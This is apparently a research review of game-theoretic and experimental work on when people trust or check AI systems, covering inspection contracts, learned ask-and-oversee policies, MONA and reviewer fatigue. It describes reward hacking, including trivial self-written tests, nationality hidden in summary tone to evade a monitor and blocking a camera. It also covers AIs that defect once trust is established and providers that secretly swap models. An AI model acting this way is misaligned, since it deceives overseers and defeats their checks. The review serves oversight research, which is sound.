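Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Check?*, separate the two sides. Users decide whether to adopt an AI system and how often to check it, while developers make either safe or unsafe systems. A safe system is worth b to a user each round. An unsafe one is worth μb, where μ can be negative. These are the user's average payoffs per round:

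| User's strategy | Developer is safe | Developer is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always adopt, never check | b | μb |
| Never adopt | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat, checking every round | b − ε | μb/r − ε |
| Check less after a run of θ good rounds | b − ε[θ + (r − θ)p]/r | μb/r − ε |
| Check less after a run of θ bad rounds | b − ε | μb/r − ε[θ + (r − θ)p]/r |

The term μb/r appears because a user who checks adopts an unsafe system only once and then stops. (Bashir and colleagues allow θ and p to differ between the last two strategies.)

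Trust can greatly reduce the payoff a user loses to checking. Suppose there are 100 rounds, each check lowers the user's payoff by 0.5, and the user checks the first 10 rounds and then one round in ten. The user makes 10 + 90 × 0.1 = 19 checks on average, which lowers the payoff by 9.5 in total, or 0.095 a round. Checking every round would lower it by 0.5 a round.

A developer earns a benefit whenever a user adopts its system. Safety costs the developer c, and an unsafe developer instead pays a penalty v for each round of use. Bashir and colleagues find three long-run regimes:

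- Developers make unsafe systems and nobody adopts them. This is stable if unsafe systems harm users.
- Developers make unsafe systems and everybody adopts them. This is stable if even unsafe systems are worth having and the penalty is smaller than the cost of safety.
- Developers make safe systems and everybody adopts them. This is stable if the penalty is larger than the cost of safety.

If unsafe systems are harmful and the penalty is large enough, the good regime and the no-adoption regime are both stable, so a market can get stuck without adoption even under effective regulation.

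In their simulations of how users' and developers' choices evolve, the penalty is only 0.1, while safety costs 0.5 and unsafe systems do harm. By the conditions above, safe systems can't last if users stop checking altogether. The results therefore show what users' own checks can achieve when the penalty is too weak to sustain safe systems on its own.

When the cost of checking is low, developers quickly become safe, and most users settle on the strategy of checking less after a bad run. At a cost of 0.5, the market cycles. Users stop checking because the systems are safe, some developers take advantage of this, and users start checking again. At a cost of 1.0, users don't find frequent checking worthwhile and adopt systems blindly, developers switch to unsafe systems, and adoption collapses.

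The payoffs help to explain the cycle. The benefit of adoption is 4 for each side, and each pair meets for 10 rounds. A safe developer earns 4 − 0.5 = 3.5 a round. An unsafe one earns 3.9 from a user who never checks but only 0.39 from one who checks and leaves. If everybody is willing to adopt, safety is the better choice for developers as long as more than about 11% of users check. Those few users protect everyone else, but each of them would save money by leaving the checking to others. (The 11% follows from the paper's payoffs by arithmetic.)

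Bashir and colleagues also simulated users and developers who learn from their own experience instead of copying others, and cooperation was more robust. When checking had a cost of 1.0, enough users still checked occasionally to keep developers safe, and cooperation collapsed completely only at 2.0. When the learners tried random strategies 10% of the time instead of 1%, 56% of developers were safe even at 2.0. A market seems to be safer when some users keep checking at random than when all of them quickly learn to stop.

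Bashir and colleagues conclude that policy should combine easy checks with meaningful penalties. Their model supports this, but it understates how hard penalties are to impose, because unsafe developers incur the penalty even when none of their users check, as if a regulator always caught them.

A more serious limitation is that each developer's strategy is either always safe or always unsafe, which excludes the trust-based defector of the two earlier models. If a developer's behaviour never changed, a user could learn everything about it from one accurate check, so the model can't be used to measure the value of checking once trust exists.

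Adding such a defector to the 100-round example gives a rough answer. Suppose it behaves for 10 rounds and then does 50 of damage each round until a check exposes it and the user drops it. Constant checking would expose it after one harmful round, while checking one round in ten would take ten harmful rounds on average, adding 450 of damage. With an honest developer, the lighter checking saves 81 checks, worth 40.5. Lighter checking therefore does better on average only if fewer than about 8% of developers are defectors.

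The user could also choose the later checking rate. If a share s of developers are defectors, the rate that minimises the cost of checks plus damage is about

p = √[50s / (45(1 − s))]

where 45 is the cost of checking an honest developer in all 90 later rounds. If 1% of developers are defectors, the best rate is about 11%. If 4% are, it is about 22%. The best rate rises roughly with the square root of the danger, so an overseer who becomes four times as suspicious should check about twice as often. If each harmful round did 5,000 of damage instead of 50, constant checking would be best even with 1% defectors.

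### Announcing an inspection rate

In that calculation, the defector cheats no matter how often the overseer checks. An AI that responds to incentives may not cheat at all if it expects enough checks, but the overseer has to convince it that the checks will happen.

The earlier agent gains 10 from an unnoticed shortcut and loses 90 if caught. Suppose the overseer loses 1 by checking, but a check prevents a loss of 20 if the agent has taken a shortcut. If she decides afresh each round and considers only that round, she will check only when she thinks the chance of a shortcut is at least 5%. But if the agent expected her to check often enough to deter it, it would never take a shortcut, and she would stop checking. In the only equilibrium, both choose at random, with the agent taking a shortcut 5% of the time and the overseer checking 10% of the time. She loses an average of 1 a round.

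If the overseer could commit to checking 11% of the time, the agent would do best never to cut a corner, and she would lose only 0.11 a round. But in any one round she would prefer to skip the check, since she expects to find nothing. She gains from announcing this policy only if she keeps to it, perhaps by having a random-number generator choose the cases and a colleague make sure she checks them. An overseer who is myopic about time would abandon the policy as soon as the agent stopped cutting corners.

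This is compatible with hiding when trust begins, as Han and colleagues recommend. The agent should know how often she will check overall, but not in which rounds.

*Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) studies a related problem in which a user pays an AI provider that might secretly substitute a cheaper model. The user sees a cheap, rough signal of quality and can pay for a closer inspection. The contract specifies the payments and when the user will inspect.

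In one of their examples, a good model costs the provider 1 and produces work worth 2 to the user, while a bad model costs nothing and produces nothing of value. The rough signal carries no information, but an inspection costing 1 shows which model the provider used. If the user always inspects and pays 1 for the good model, the cost of inspection uses up the whole gain. Random inspection appears to solve this, because if the user inspects with probability p and pays 1/p when the inspection confirms the good model, the provider still expects to receive 1 for using it.

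| Chance of inspection | Payment if the good model is confirmed | User's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0 |
| 10% | 10 | 0.90 |
| 1% | 100 | 0.99 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 0.9999 |

(The figures below the first row are this report's own calculations from the example.) The user can always do better by inspecting less often and promising a larger payment, but if the user never inspects, the provider has no reason to use the good model. So there is no best contract. The contracts also become less realistic as the payment grows, because few users could pay the largest sums and a provider with even a slight dislike of risk would refuse a tiny chance of a very large payment.

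The same thing happens with punishments. If the agent lost 9,990 instead of 90 when caught, checking 0.1% of rounds would be enough to deter it. But an agent can't lose more than all its future work, and a company may hesitate to impose a ruinous penalty that a faulty check could trigger.

Saig and colleagues prove that either of two restrictions guarantees that a best contract exists. Under the first, the user can commit to payments but not to an inspection rate. Random inspection is then believable only if the user is indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting, so the user must pay more for uninspected work than for work confirmed to be good, and the difference must equal the cost of an inspection. Under the second, an inspection can lower the payment but never raise it. In the example above, each restriction removes all the advantage of random inspection. Inspecting half the time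 would cost the user 3 in total under the first and 2.5 under the second, compared with 2 for inspecting every time. Saig and colleagues show that random inspection still helps in some other cases.

They also tested contracts without random inspection, in which whether the user inspects depends on the rough signal. With data from a question-answering benchmark, the best contract had the user inspect only short answers. The user paid $0.47 for a short answer if human judges preferred it to a reference answer, and $0.03 for any long answer. The user's expected gain was $1.00 per answer, 14% more than under the best alternative that didn't adapt. That gain depends on assumed values, including $2 for a good answer. In a second test, on coding tasks, the best contract with cheap inspections had the user look more closely at code that had passed all the initial tests. As inspections became more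 expensive, the user instead inspected code that had failed them all, and finally inspected nothing.

All these results assume that the AI's side understands the announced rule and responds in its own best interest. This is reasonable for a company that chooses which model to run, but less so for the model itself. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026), which designs penalties for language-model agents in online marketplaces, notes that such agents are sensitive to their prompts and don't reliably choose the best response. A penalty that would deter a rational cheat may therefore have no effect on them. An overseer who announces an 11% inspection rate would need to test whether her agent behaves differently at that rate than with no inspections.

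## Policies learned in simulation and by language models

Real overseers and AI systems are more likely to adjust to each other by trial and error than to calculate a best joint plan. They can learn a good division of oversight this way, but independent learners tend toward one only in some games, and the result also depends on where they start.

### When more autonomy can't hurt the human

Overman and Bayati model oversight as a Markov game, in which each choice affects both the current payoff and the next situation, or state. A state might be a robot's position on a map, which both players can see.

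Their main results concern Markov potential games. In such a game, a single function Φ, the potential, tracks both players' incentives. When one player changes their rule and the other doesn't, that player's total payoff changes by exactly as much as Φ. Each total payoff V therefore has two parts:

V(AI) = Φ(both rules) + U(human's rule)

V(human) = Φ(both rules) + W(AI's rule)

A player's own choices can't affect the second part. For the human, W might be her irritation at interruptions, which depends only on how often the AI asks.

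Overman and Bayati add an "ask-burden" assumption that W never falls when the AI switches from asking to playing, which means that being asked has no separate benefit for the human. Their first theorem states that if the AI gains by switching from ask to play in some state, the human can't lose by it. The switch leaves U unchanged, so the AI's gain must be a rise in Φ. The human receives the same rise in Φ, plus a change in W that is zero or positive.

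The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the players the same payoff, as Tong does. The theorem is then almost trivial, because anything that raises one payoff raises the other. Overman and Bayati also describe a version with separate payoffs, in which the human can only approve a proposal or shut the system down. In a single round, this version has a potential Φ only if the proposal's value to the AI, A, equals its value to the human, H. (This argument is not in the paper.) Suppose the AI starts by asking and the human by trusting. If she switches to overseeing, her payoff changes by −H. If the AI then switches to playing, its payoff changes by A. She can now go back to trusting, and the AI can go back to asking, without changing their own payoffs. Φ must then return to its starting value, which requires A = H. In this case the guarantee covers only an AI that values the proposal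 exactly as the human does.

The supplier's robot from the previous section shows what can happen when a game has no potential function and the theorem therefore doesn't apply. If the robot plays on an unsound shelf instead of asking an operator who would stop it, it gains its fee of 150 and she loses 840.

The ask-burden assumption can also fail on its own. For example, if each ask produced a record that the human's auditors wanted, the AI could gain a little by playing instead of asking, while the human would go without the record.

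Overman and Bayati prove a weaker result for players whose payoffs differ slightly. If each player's payoff is a shared amount plus a private amount of at most κ per round, a switch to playing that benefits the AI can lower the human's total by at most 4κ/(1 − γ). This limit can be very loose. It is 200 when κ = 0.5 and γ = 0.99.

### Safety with the least oversight

The second theorem assumes a shared payoff with three penalties: λ for each unsafe action, another for each time the AI asks, and a third for each time the human chooses to oversee. The designer must list the unsafe actions in advance. If some pair of rules never leads to an unsafe action, the safe pair with the lowest total penalty for asking and overseeing is an equilibrium among safe pairs. Safe pairs never incur λ, so their payoff is the negative of this total. Neither player can raise the payoff while staying safe, because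 that would require a safe pair with an even lower total.

Making the AI safe also need not greatly reduce its task performance. If each correction loses at most ε of the task's value compared with letting the original system continue, the total loss is at most ε/(1 − γ).

The theorem shows that a good pair of rules exists, but learners still have to find it. Overman and Bayati use independent policy gradient, in which each player repeatedly shifts towards choices that have led to higher rewards. In a potential game, this process settles close to an equilibrium, but not necessarily the good pair. "Never ask, always trust" is also an equilibrium, however large λ is, because neither player can prevent the harm alone. Independent learners can't leave it by changing both rules at once, as the imagined coordinator could.

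In practice, they can avoid it by starting with enough asking and overseeing. Overman and Bayati's first experiment sets λ at 50 and applies a penalty of 0.1 each time the AI asks or the human chooses to oversee. For a proposal that would certainly cause harm, asking is worthwhile if the human oversees more than 0.2% of the time, and overseeing is worthwhile if the AI asks more than 0.2% of the time. (Both figures follow from the penalties.) The players start at about 50%, so both have an incentive to move towards the safe equilibrium.

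The experiment takes place on a 10-by-12 grid. A simulated agent learns an efficient route to a goal, and the researchers then put lava in three places along it. Without intervention, the agent walks through all three. The simulated human can recognise lava but doesn't know where the goal is, so she picks a random safe move when she intervenes.

Over 5,000 rounds of training, the two players learned to ask and oversee near the lava and to leave the agent alone elsewhere. Violations fell from about 15% to zero within the first 2,500 rounds, and the intervention rate settled at 28.2%. The agent still reached the goal, so even a clumsy overseer can be useful if she steps in at the right places.

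In a variant, the AI lost 0.05 each time it asked and the human lost 0.5 each time she oversaw. The AI ended up asking at about 40% of steps and the human overseeing at about 32%, again with no violations. The guarantee for slightly different payoffs explains little of this success, because its limit of 200 is four times the penalty for stepping in lava, so a result with several violations would also have satisfied it.

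### Two language models learn to share oversight

For a more realistic test, Overman and Bayati used ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 scenarios in which AI assistants use tools such as email, smart locks and trading accounts. In one scenario, a user is hosting a party at 8 pm and asks the assistant to give house access to everyone on the invitation email. The assistant could misread the guest list, and the user hasn't said when the access should end.

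Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, converted each scenario into a short sequence of steps, usually with two or three risky ones. At a risky step, the harm usually happens unless the AI asks and the human oversees, in which case it never does. The penalty is 3 for asking and 3 for overseeing, or 6 for both at the same step.

Both players were copies of the language model Qwen3-30B, each with its own small set of trainable weights. The researchers trained them on 114 scenarios and tested them on the other 30. Across ten training runs, the average test payoff rose from about −20 to +8.4.

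| | AI asks | Simulated human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| **Risky steps** | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| **Safe steps** | 3.9% | 2.7% |

Overman and Bayati don't report a violation rate for this test. If the two models' lapses were independent, about 0.8% of risky steps would go without oversight, and slightly fewer would end in harm.

They also did not run simpler policies for comparison, although they calculated what some would earn in the smart-lock scenario. Never intervening would earn −32, and intervening at every step about −18. They calculated +21 for intervening at only the two risky steps, but this seems to include the penalty for intervening at just one of them and to leave out a 30% chance that the overseer halts the task. With both included, the figure is between 10.5 and 12.6, which is closer to the trained models' average of 8.4.

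This shows that two language models can learn to coordinate without a central planner, but they were helped a lot by instructions in their prompts for the AI to ask, and the human to oversee, when an action was risky or the task was unclear. Before training had much effect, the AI asked and the human oversaw at about 85% of risky steps and 40–50% of safe ones. Training mostly taught them to stop intervening at safe steps.

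The "human" was also a language model, and it read the same description of each step as the AI, including the missing end time. The overseer therefore couldn't learn anything new about the proposal from an ask, so the experiment can't show whether practice would teach an overseer to stop ignoring asks. The executive in Tong's example, by contrast, would have had to learn to respond to a bug that she couldn't see.

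### One-step reasoning and planning ahead

How far ahead a language model looks may depend on how it is told to reason. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, studies repeated games between language models that were not specially trained for them. Older theory assumed that players always choose the best response to their beliefs. Language models choose partly at random, so Kang makes the weaker assumption that they learn the other player's strategy from past moves, roughly following Bayes' rule, and eventually respond almost as well as possible. Kang proves that, under some further conditions, such players end up close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

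A player who predicts only the other's next move and responds to it can reach an equilibrium of the single round but generally can't sustain cooperation that depends on later rounds. In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the previous section, a one-step reasoner who expects cooperation defects, because defecting yields 2 and cooperating yields 1. A planner facing someone who would retaliate forever cooperates, because receiving 1 in every round is worth 20 at γ = 0.95, while defecting yields 2 now and nothing later.

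Kang tested three ways of deciding with Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model. In the first, the model behaved as it ordinarily would. In the second, Kang prompted it to predict the other player's next move and respond. In the third, it drew a guess about the other player's whole strategy from its beliefs and chose the best long-term plan against that strategy. Each version played against itself in five games, ranging from the Prisoner's Dilemma to a contest between shops over promotions. Kang reports that the simulations confirmed the theory and that the long-term planner sustained cooperation where one-step reasoning couldn't.

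A language model simulating a human overseer might therefore be myopic under one prompt and patient under another. Its apparent myopia may only reflect how the researcher set up the decision, so it is poor evidence of how far ahead people look.

Kang's games also leave out the main difficulty in Tong's, because neither player knows of a hidden harm that the other should infer from a request. The players see each other's moves, though in one extension they have to learn their own payoffs from noisy results. The model also plays against a copy of itself, which probably makes the other player easier to predict. Two patient players who begin with "never ask, always trust" could learn each other's strategies perfectly and still keep playing that way.

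### A short-sighted AI with a far-sighted overseer

An AI that looks ahead can be dangerous. Reinforcement learning rewards a system for what it does, and the system may learn to earn the reward in ways its designers didn't want, which researchers call reward hacking. Some hacks take several steps, with an early action that looks harmless but makes later cheating possible. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes to remove the incentive for multi-step hacks by training the AI on one step at a time. The overseer looks ahead instead, judging how useful each action is likely to be later. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

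Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action with the highest value of

reward now + expected future rewards

whereas MONA uses

reward now + overseer's approval

The approval must be a forecast of the action's results. If it depended on the actual results, the AI could again gain by setting up a later hack.

In one experiment, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, first writes tests for a programming problem and then writes code, which earns reward for passing those tests. A second model checks that the tests are correct but not that they are thorough. Suppose correct tests earn 0.1 whether they are easy or hard. The code then earns 1.0 on easy tests and 0.6 on hard ones (these two figures are invented). Ordinary training favours easy tests because they lead to a total reward of 1.1 rather than 0.7. MONA counts only the 0.1 for the tests themselves when training the model to write them,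 so the model has no incentive to make them easy.

The model with ordinary training learned to write trivial tests and earned more reward than the MONA model, but its code did worse on separate, high-quality tests.

In the second experiment, the model had to summarise a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary alone. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. After ordinary training, the model hid the nationality in the tone of the summary, for example by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor looking for mentions of nationality detected almost nothing. The MONA model's decisions didn't depend on nationality, and it scored about as well as it could without that information.

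When the researchers instead based approval on how the task turned out after a fixed copy of the model finished it, the hidden signals came back. An overseer who wants the benefits of MONA therefore can't wait to see an action's outcome before approving it. But the overseer in Tong's repeated game relies on outcomes to discover a fault.

The third experiment has an agent push a box into a hole on a grid while a camera watches. The episode should end after one box, but the agent can score twice by blocking the camera with a box. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) checked the published result using the original team's released data and found cheating in 91.5% of cases with ordinary training and none with MONA.

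Those MONA figures assume ideal approval, calculated from a policy that already behaves well. The follow-up also tested approval from a trained model, which is closer to what a real overseer could provide. The best version never cheated in small pilot runs, but this was partly because it rarely got anything done. It did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under ideal approval. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* attributes the gap to too little optimisation, so longer training might close some of it.

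The method sacrifices some capability. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best policy if the approval correctly measures the long-term value of each action, but people can't give such approval for plans they don't understand. They give the example of Move 37, which AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first took it for a blunder, and an overseer would probably not have approved it. They propose MONA for much more capable systems, whose hacks people might be unable to detect, and don't recommend it for current ones.

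A compromise is to let the AI plan a few steps ahead. In the camera experiment, a longer planning horizon made up for poor approval, and even with very noisy approval, some horizons gave good performance without cheating. However, longer horizons led the AI to cheat again.

MONA also depends on what the overseer can foresee. An executive who can't see the bug in the authentication rewrite will approve it under MONA too. Training on single steps could even discourage asking when it is useful. When the warehouse robot believed that only one operator in 20 minded falls, asking lost 58 in the current round but was worthwhile because the robot could use what it learned in later rounds. A robot trained on one round at a time would stop asking, unless the operator's approval added at least 58 for the value of that information.

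### A reviewer who gets tired

In the models so far, every request carries the same penalty, and the overseer's judgment does not get worse as requests accumulate. Overman and Bayati warn, in a summary for general readers, that people stop giving useful answers if an AI asks too often, but their game does not include this effect.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, adds it. A program called a guard gives each action of a coding agent a risk score and escalates those above a threshold to a human reviewer. After ℓ escalations, the probability that she catches a dangerous action is

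r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 · max(0, ℓ − C))

where C is her capacity. With C = 25, she is perfect for the first 25 reviews and then loses two percentage points with each one. By the 45th she catches 60% of dangerous actions, and from the 65th on only 20%. She never gets a rest.

A guard that escalates too little lets dangerous actions run unseen, while one that escalates too much sends them to someone who has stopped reading. The least harm gets through somewhere in between:

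| Capacity | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions that get through at that rate | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The formula also gives a rough rule for when to escalate a single action. Suppose the reviewer's catch rate is down to 60%, and ten more dangerous actions will reach her before it hits the floor of 20%. One extra request makes her two points less likely to catch each of them, so on average 0.2 more dangerous actions get through. If the action has probability p of being dangerous, escalating it catches 0.6p dangerous actions on average, so the guard should escalate it only if p is above a third.

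A guard that is myopic about time would not account for this. Turan first scored the guard without fatigue, with penalties of 1 for a false alarm, 5 for letting through an action that needed approval and 50 for letting through one that should never run. By that measure, the guard did best by escalating almost everything. Each request uses up attention that a later one may need, so looking ahead gives the guard a reason to ask less, whereas it gave the warehouse robot a reason to ask more.

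The data limit how far the percentages can be trusted. Turan labelled 125 coding actions by hand, many of them deliberately difficult, and classed 83 as dangerous, a far higher share than in ordinary work. The guard's scores came mostly from a language model that judged these cases poorly. Three more language-model reviewers, told to be cautious, pragmatic or strict about compliance, agreed only moderately. The pragmatic one called 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45, so a simulated reviewer's standards, like a simulated player's foresight, depend heavily on the prompt.

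Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it in people, and says that the best escalation rate is below 100% because of that assumption. If reviewers recovered after a break, or if requests came slowly enough, escalating everything might be safest. A designer would need to know how quickly real reviewers tire and recover before choosing a rate.

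## Experiments with people who decide whether to check

No published experiment appears to run the full oversight game with human players. But researchers have separately tested some of its assumptions about the person, including whether she responds to signs of doubt and how much a rare accident changes her behaviour.

### Do people search more when the AI is wrong?

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people in the United States eight difficult medical questions each. A language model had already answered four of the questions correctly and four incorrectly. Before giving their own answer, participants could open the links the model had supplied or search the web. They earned $12 an hour.

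Four groups of 48 people saw the same answers with different displays. The baseline group saw no sign of uncertainty. The second group saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, and the third saw each word shaded by how uncertain the model was about it. The fourth saw a diagram that split the answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score.

With the diagram, participants searched the web for 15.7% of the questions the AI had answered correctly and 33.9% of those it had answered incorrectly. Nobody told them which answers were wrong, so this tests whether people treat a signal as credible. Someone who thought the scores were meaningless would search equally often whatever the scores were, much as Tong's myopic overseer ignores an ask.

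But people can find wrong answers suspicious even without scores. The baseline group accepted 83% of the right answers and only 52% of the wrong ones. It also searched more often when the AI was wrong (33.2%, against 26.5% when it was right, in the paper's results table), but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Both groups therefore searched for about a third of the wrong answers, and the diagram seems mainly to have helped people see when they could skip a search. An AI that asks selectively should help an overseer in the same way, since she can check less when it doesn't ask.

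At best, the comparison suggests that the display made the difference. The rise was significant in one group and not in the other, but proving an effect of the display requires a significant difference between the two rises. Villavicencio and colleagues report such a difference only for the use of links.

The extra searches also didn't produce better answers. Participants with the diagram were right 64.6% of the time, against 65.7% in the baseline group, and they too accepted 52% of the wrong answers. In Tong's game, an overseer who steps in always prevents the harm, but in this experiment a person could respond to the warning, check, and still get the answer wrong. One participant who reported verifying carefully and feeling very confident scored 50%.

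The form of the signal mattered too. Shading individual words raised agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0% and had no significant effect on searching. So a designer who adds a warning to an approval screen can't assume it will make people more careful.

### How far does a recommendation move people?

Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, measured changes in belief directly. ("DGP" means data-generating process, here whatever produces the AI's recommendations.) They showed 377 US residents 160 photographs of faces, one per round, and asked for the probability that each person was over 21. They then gave participants an AI assistant's assessment, either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and let them revise their answer. Participants received $6, plus a chance of another $6 that rose with the accuracy of one randomly chosen answer.

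The AI was right about 76% of the time. It recommended "over" for 82.5% of the people who were over 21 and 30% of those who were under. These rates determine how far each recommendation should move a participant's belief, if the AI's and the participant's readings of a photograph are independent given the person's true age.

| Belief that the person is over 21 | AI's recommendation | Average belief afterwards | Belief under Bayes' rule |
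|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | Over 21 | 31.8% | 6.6% |
| 97.6% | Under 21 | 77.6% | 91.0% |
| About 45% | Over 21 | About 53% | 69% |
| About 55% | Under 21 | About 47% | 23% |

The last column is calculated from the AI's rates. Participants who were nearly certain revised their beliefs too much when the AI disagreed with them, and those who were unsure revised theirs too little. An executive who is 95% sure that her agent is sound might therefore react more strongly to an imperfect warning than Bayes' rule requires.

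But the averages include the 78.6% of rounds in which participants left their belief unchanged. Their first judgment matched the AI's in only 62.5% of rounds, so even if they never changed their belief when they agreed with the AI, they must have ignored at least 43% of the disagreements. Ignoring the AI limited their accuracy, which rose from 61.8% before the recommendation to 66.2% after it, while the AI's was 76%. Kovach and colleagues point to similar results for professional radiologists, who gave an AI's predictions too little weight and on average performed no better with them.

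This matters for the warehouse, where the failure occurs only if the operator neglects almost everything an ask reveals. The experiment suggests that such complete neglect is common in single decisions, even though it isn't the average response. If an operator ignored 43% of asks and acted on the rest, asking about unsound shelves would still gain the team about 42 a round, less than half of the 96 it could have gained. (This is only a rough guide, because guessing an age isn't the same as preventing an accident.)

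In a setup close to Tong's commonly understood protocol, Kovach and colleagues also told half the participants how often the AI was right for each age group, and repeated the figures with every recommendation. These participants updated in much the same way as the others. A rule such as "it asks only when it has found a fault" might work better because it is easier to apply than a pair of percentages, but this result is a reason to test that.

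The study provides less evidence about learning over many rounds. Participants never found out anyone's real age, so they couldn't learn how reliable the AI was from its results, and how they updated didn't change between the first and second halves.

Participants could, however, form an opinion of the AI when it contradicted something they felt sure about. Kovach and colleagues looked at 3,122 rounds in which a participant with an extreme belief heard the opposite from the AI and barely moved, presumably because the AI seemed plainly wrong. In the next round, participants revised their belief 10.7% of the time, compared with 22.0% in other cases. Lost trust could explain this gap, but so could the fact that people who rarely listen to the AI produce most of these events. After the researchers allowed for differences between participants, rounds and starting beliefs, the gap in how often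 people revised fell to 0.7 percentage points and was no longer significant. Participants still moved very slightly less towards the AI's view.

### Do rare accidents change behaviour enough?

The overseer in Tong's repeated game learns from each accident by Bayes' rule. Work on "decisions from experience", in which people choose repeatedly and learn from the results, gives some reason to doubt that people learn this way. Barron and Erev (2003) and Hertwig, Barron, Weber and Erev (2004) found that people in such situations act as if they give rare events too little weight. Prospect theory, the standard psychological account of risky choice, predicts that people who make a single decision from a written description will give rare events too much weight. An executive who reads that an agent has a 1% chance of deleting a database might therefore be more cautious than one who has used the agent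 for months.

*LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (Horowitz and Plonsky, 2025) reports an experiment in which 110 people each faced one of four decision problems 100 times. In one problem, the safe option always paid 0, while the risky one paid +1 with probability 90% and −10 with probability 10%, for an average of −0.1. Participants didn't know these odds, but after every trial they saw what both options had paid. They received £0.75, and a higher score gave them a better chance of a £0.50 bonus.

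They chose the risky option 71% of the time. In another version, the risky option usually lost 1 and occasionally gained 10, so it was better on average, but people chose it only 28% of the time. Neglect of the rare outcome can explain both results, but a general liking for risk can't.

The first gamble has the same odds as trusting the faulty coding agent, which caused an incident on 10% of days. Suppose the executive updates correctly on clean days but gives each incident only part of its proper weight in her log-odds. The bounds on her average wait before she is ready to step in then change as follows:

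| Weight she gives an incident | Average wait with a faulty agent |
|---|---|
| 100% | 27 to 46 days |
| 75% | 52 to 80 days |
| 50% | About 600 to 810 days |
| Below 48% | No finite bound |

At a weight below 48%, the clean days reassure her more than the incidents alarm her, so on average she grows more confident in a faulty agent. Enough incidents close together might still change her mind, but she might also trust the agent forever.

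The experiment doesn't show which row applies to real overseers. The risky option was only slightly worse than the safe one, so a player who underweighted the loss by just over 10% would prefer it. An agent that loses the executive 1.1 a day should be easier to recognise as bad. The sums at stake were also tiny. At least 25 people faced each choice, which is enough to show the general pattern but not to measure it precisely.

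People may also rely on a few past cases that come to mind, rather than keep the running belief that the model assumes. A player who looked at three random past trials would find no loss 73% of the time (0.9³), and would choose the gamble about as often as the participants did. An executive who judged her faulty agent this way would be willing to trust it on 73% of days, however long she had used it, because she would consider only three past days at a time.

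Participants also reacted to losses in a way that Bayes' rule wouldn't predict. Those who had just taken the gamble switched away from it 33% of the time after a loss and 22% after a gain. But those who had played safe were more likely to switch to the gamble after seeing it lose (58%) than after seeing it win (48%). Horowitz and Plonsky describe this as surprise triggering change. After a loss on the gamble, people were most willing to take it again three trials later, then gradually became more cautious. An incident may therefore change what an overseer does without making her check more.

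Horowitz and Plonsky also gave the tasks to two small language models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The models chose the losing gamble 74–90% of the time, so on average they did as badly as people or worse. But they mostly followed the option that had done best in the previous trial and showed none of the delayed reactions seen in people. A simulation that uses such models as overseers could get the average amount of checking roughly right and still be wrong about how people react to an accident.

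### A robot that earns trust before the risky job

The AI doesn't have to wait for accidents or luck to change the overseer's mind. Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, built a robot that chooses its actions partly for their effect on a person's trust. The robot clears three water bottles, a fish can and a wine glass from a table. Each time it reaches for something, the person can let it continue or take over. The team's payoffs are:

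| | Bottle | Fish can | Wine glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Robot succeeds** | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **Robot fails** | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| **Person takes over** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A person who considers only the current object should let the robot take a bottle whatever she thinks of its abilities. She should let it take the can if she thinks it will succeed more than two-thirds of the time, and the glass only above three-quarters. (These thresholds follow from the payoffs.)

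Suppose she starts at 70%, and clearing three bottles successfully would raise this to 80%. If the robot reaches for the glass first because it has the highest payoff, she will take over, and the team earns 5 if the robot then clears everything else. If the robot starts with the bottles, it can clear the whole table and earn 8. She learns from outcomes, as in Tong's repeated game, but the robot speeds up her learning by providing the safest evidence first.

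The robot can't see her trust, so it has to estimate it. To build the model, Chen and colleagues paid 222 online participants $1 each to watch videos of the robot, decide whether to take over, and rate their trust from 1 to 7 after each object. In the resulting model, trust θ changes to a new value drawn from a normal distribution with mean

α · θ + β

where α and β depend on whether the robot succeeded, failed or had the object taken from it. The robot keeps a probability for each level of trust, updates it when the person takes over or holds back, and plans the order of objects that should earn the most over the whole task.

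The researchers tested this planner with 201 people online and 20 people working with a real robot. It moved the bottles first and left the glass until its estimate of people's trust was high enough. A short-sighted version, which ignored trust, began with the glass. People took over significantly less often with the first planner than with the short-sighted one. The robot always succeeded in this comparison, so people were always right not to take over, and the result doesn't show that they would have stopped a robot that was going to fail.

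Chen and colleagues therefore also considered a robot that is likely to break the glass. If the person trusts it too much, the planner sometimes has it drop a bottle on purpose so that she will take over when it reaches for the glass. If the robot would break the glass four times in five, letting it try has an expected reward of 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 9 = −6.6, while dropping a bottle gives up only 1. The robot can't speak, so the deliberate failure in effect serves as a warning. Asking would warn her more openly, provided that she understood the request.

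The same planning would be dangerous in an AI with its own interests, such as the agent that worked honestly until it gained access to the payments system. Chen and colleagues rule out this danger by assuming that the robot and the person share a goal and that the person doesn't expect deception.

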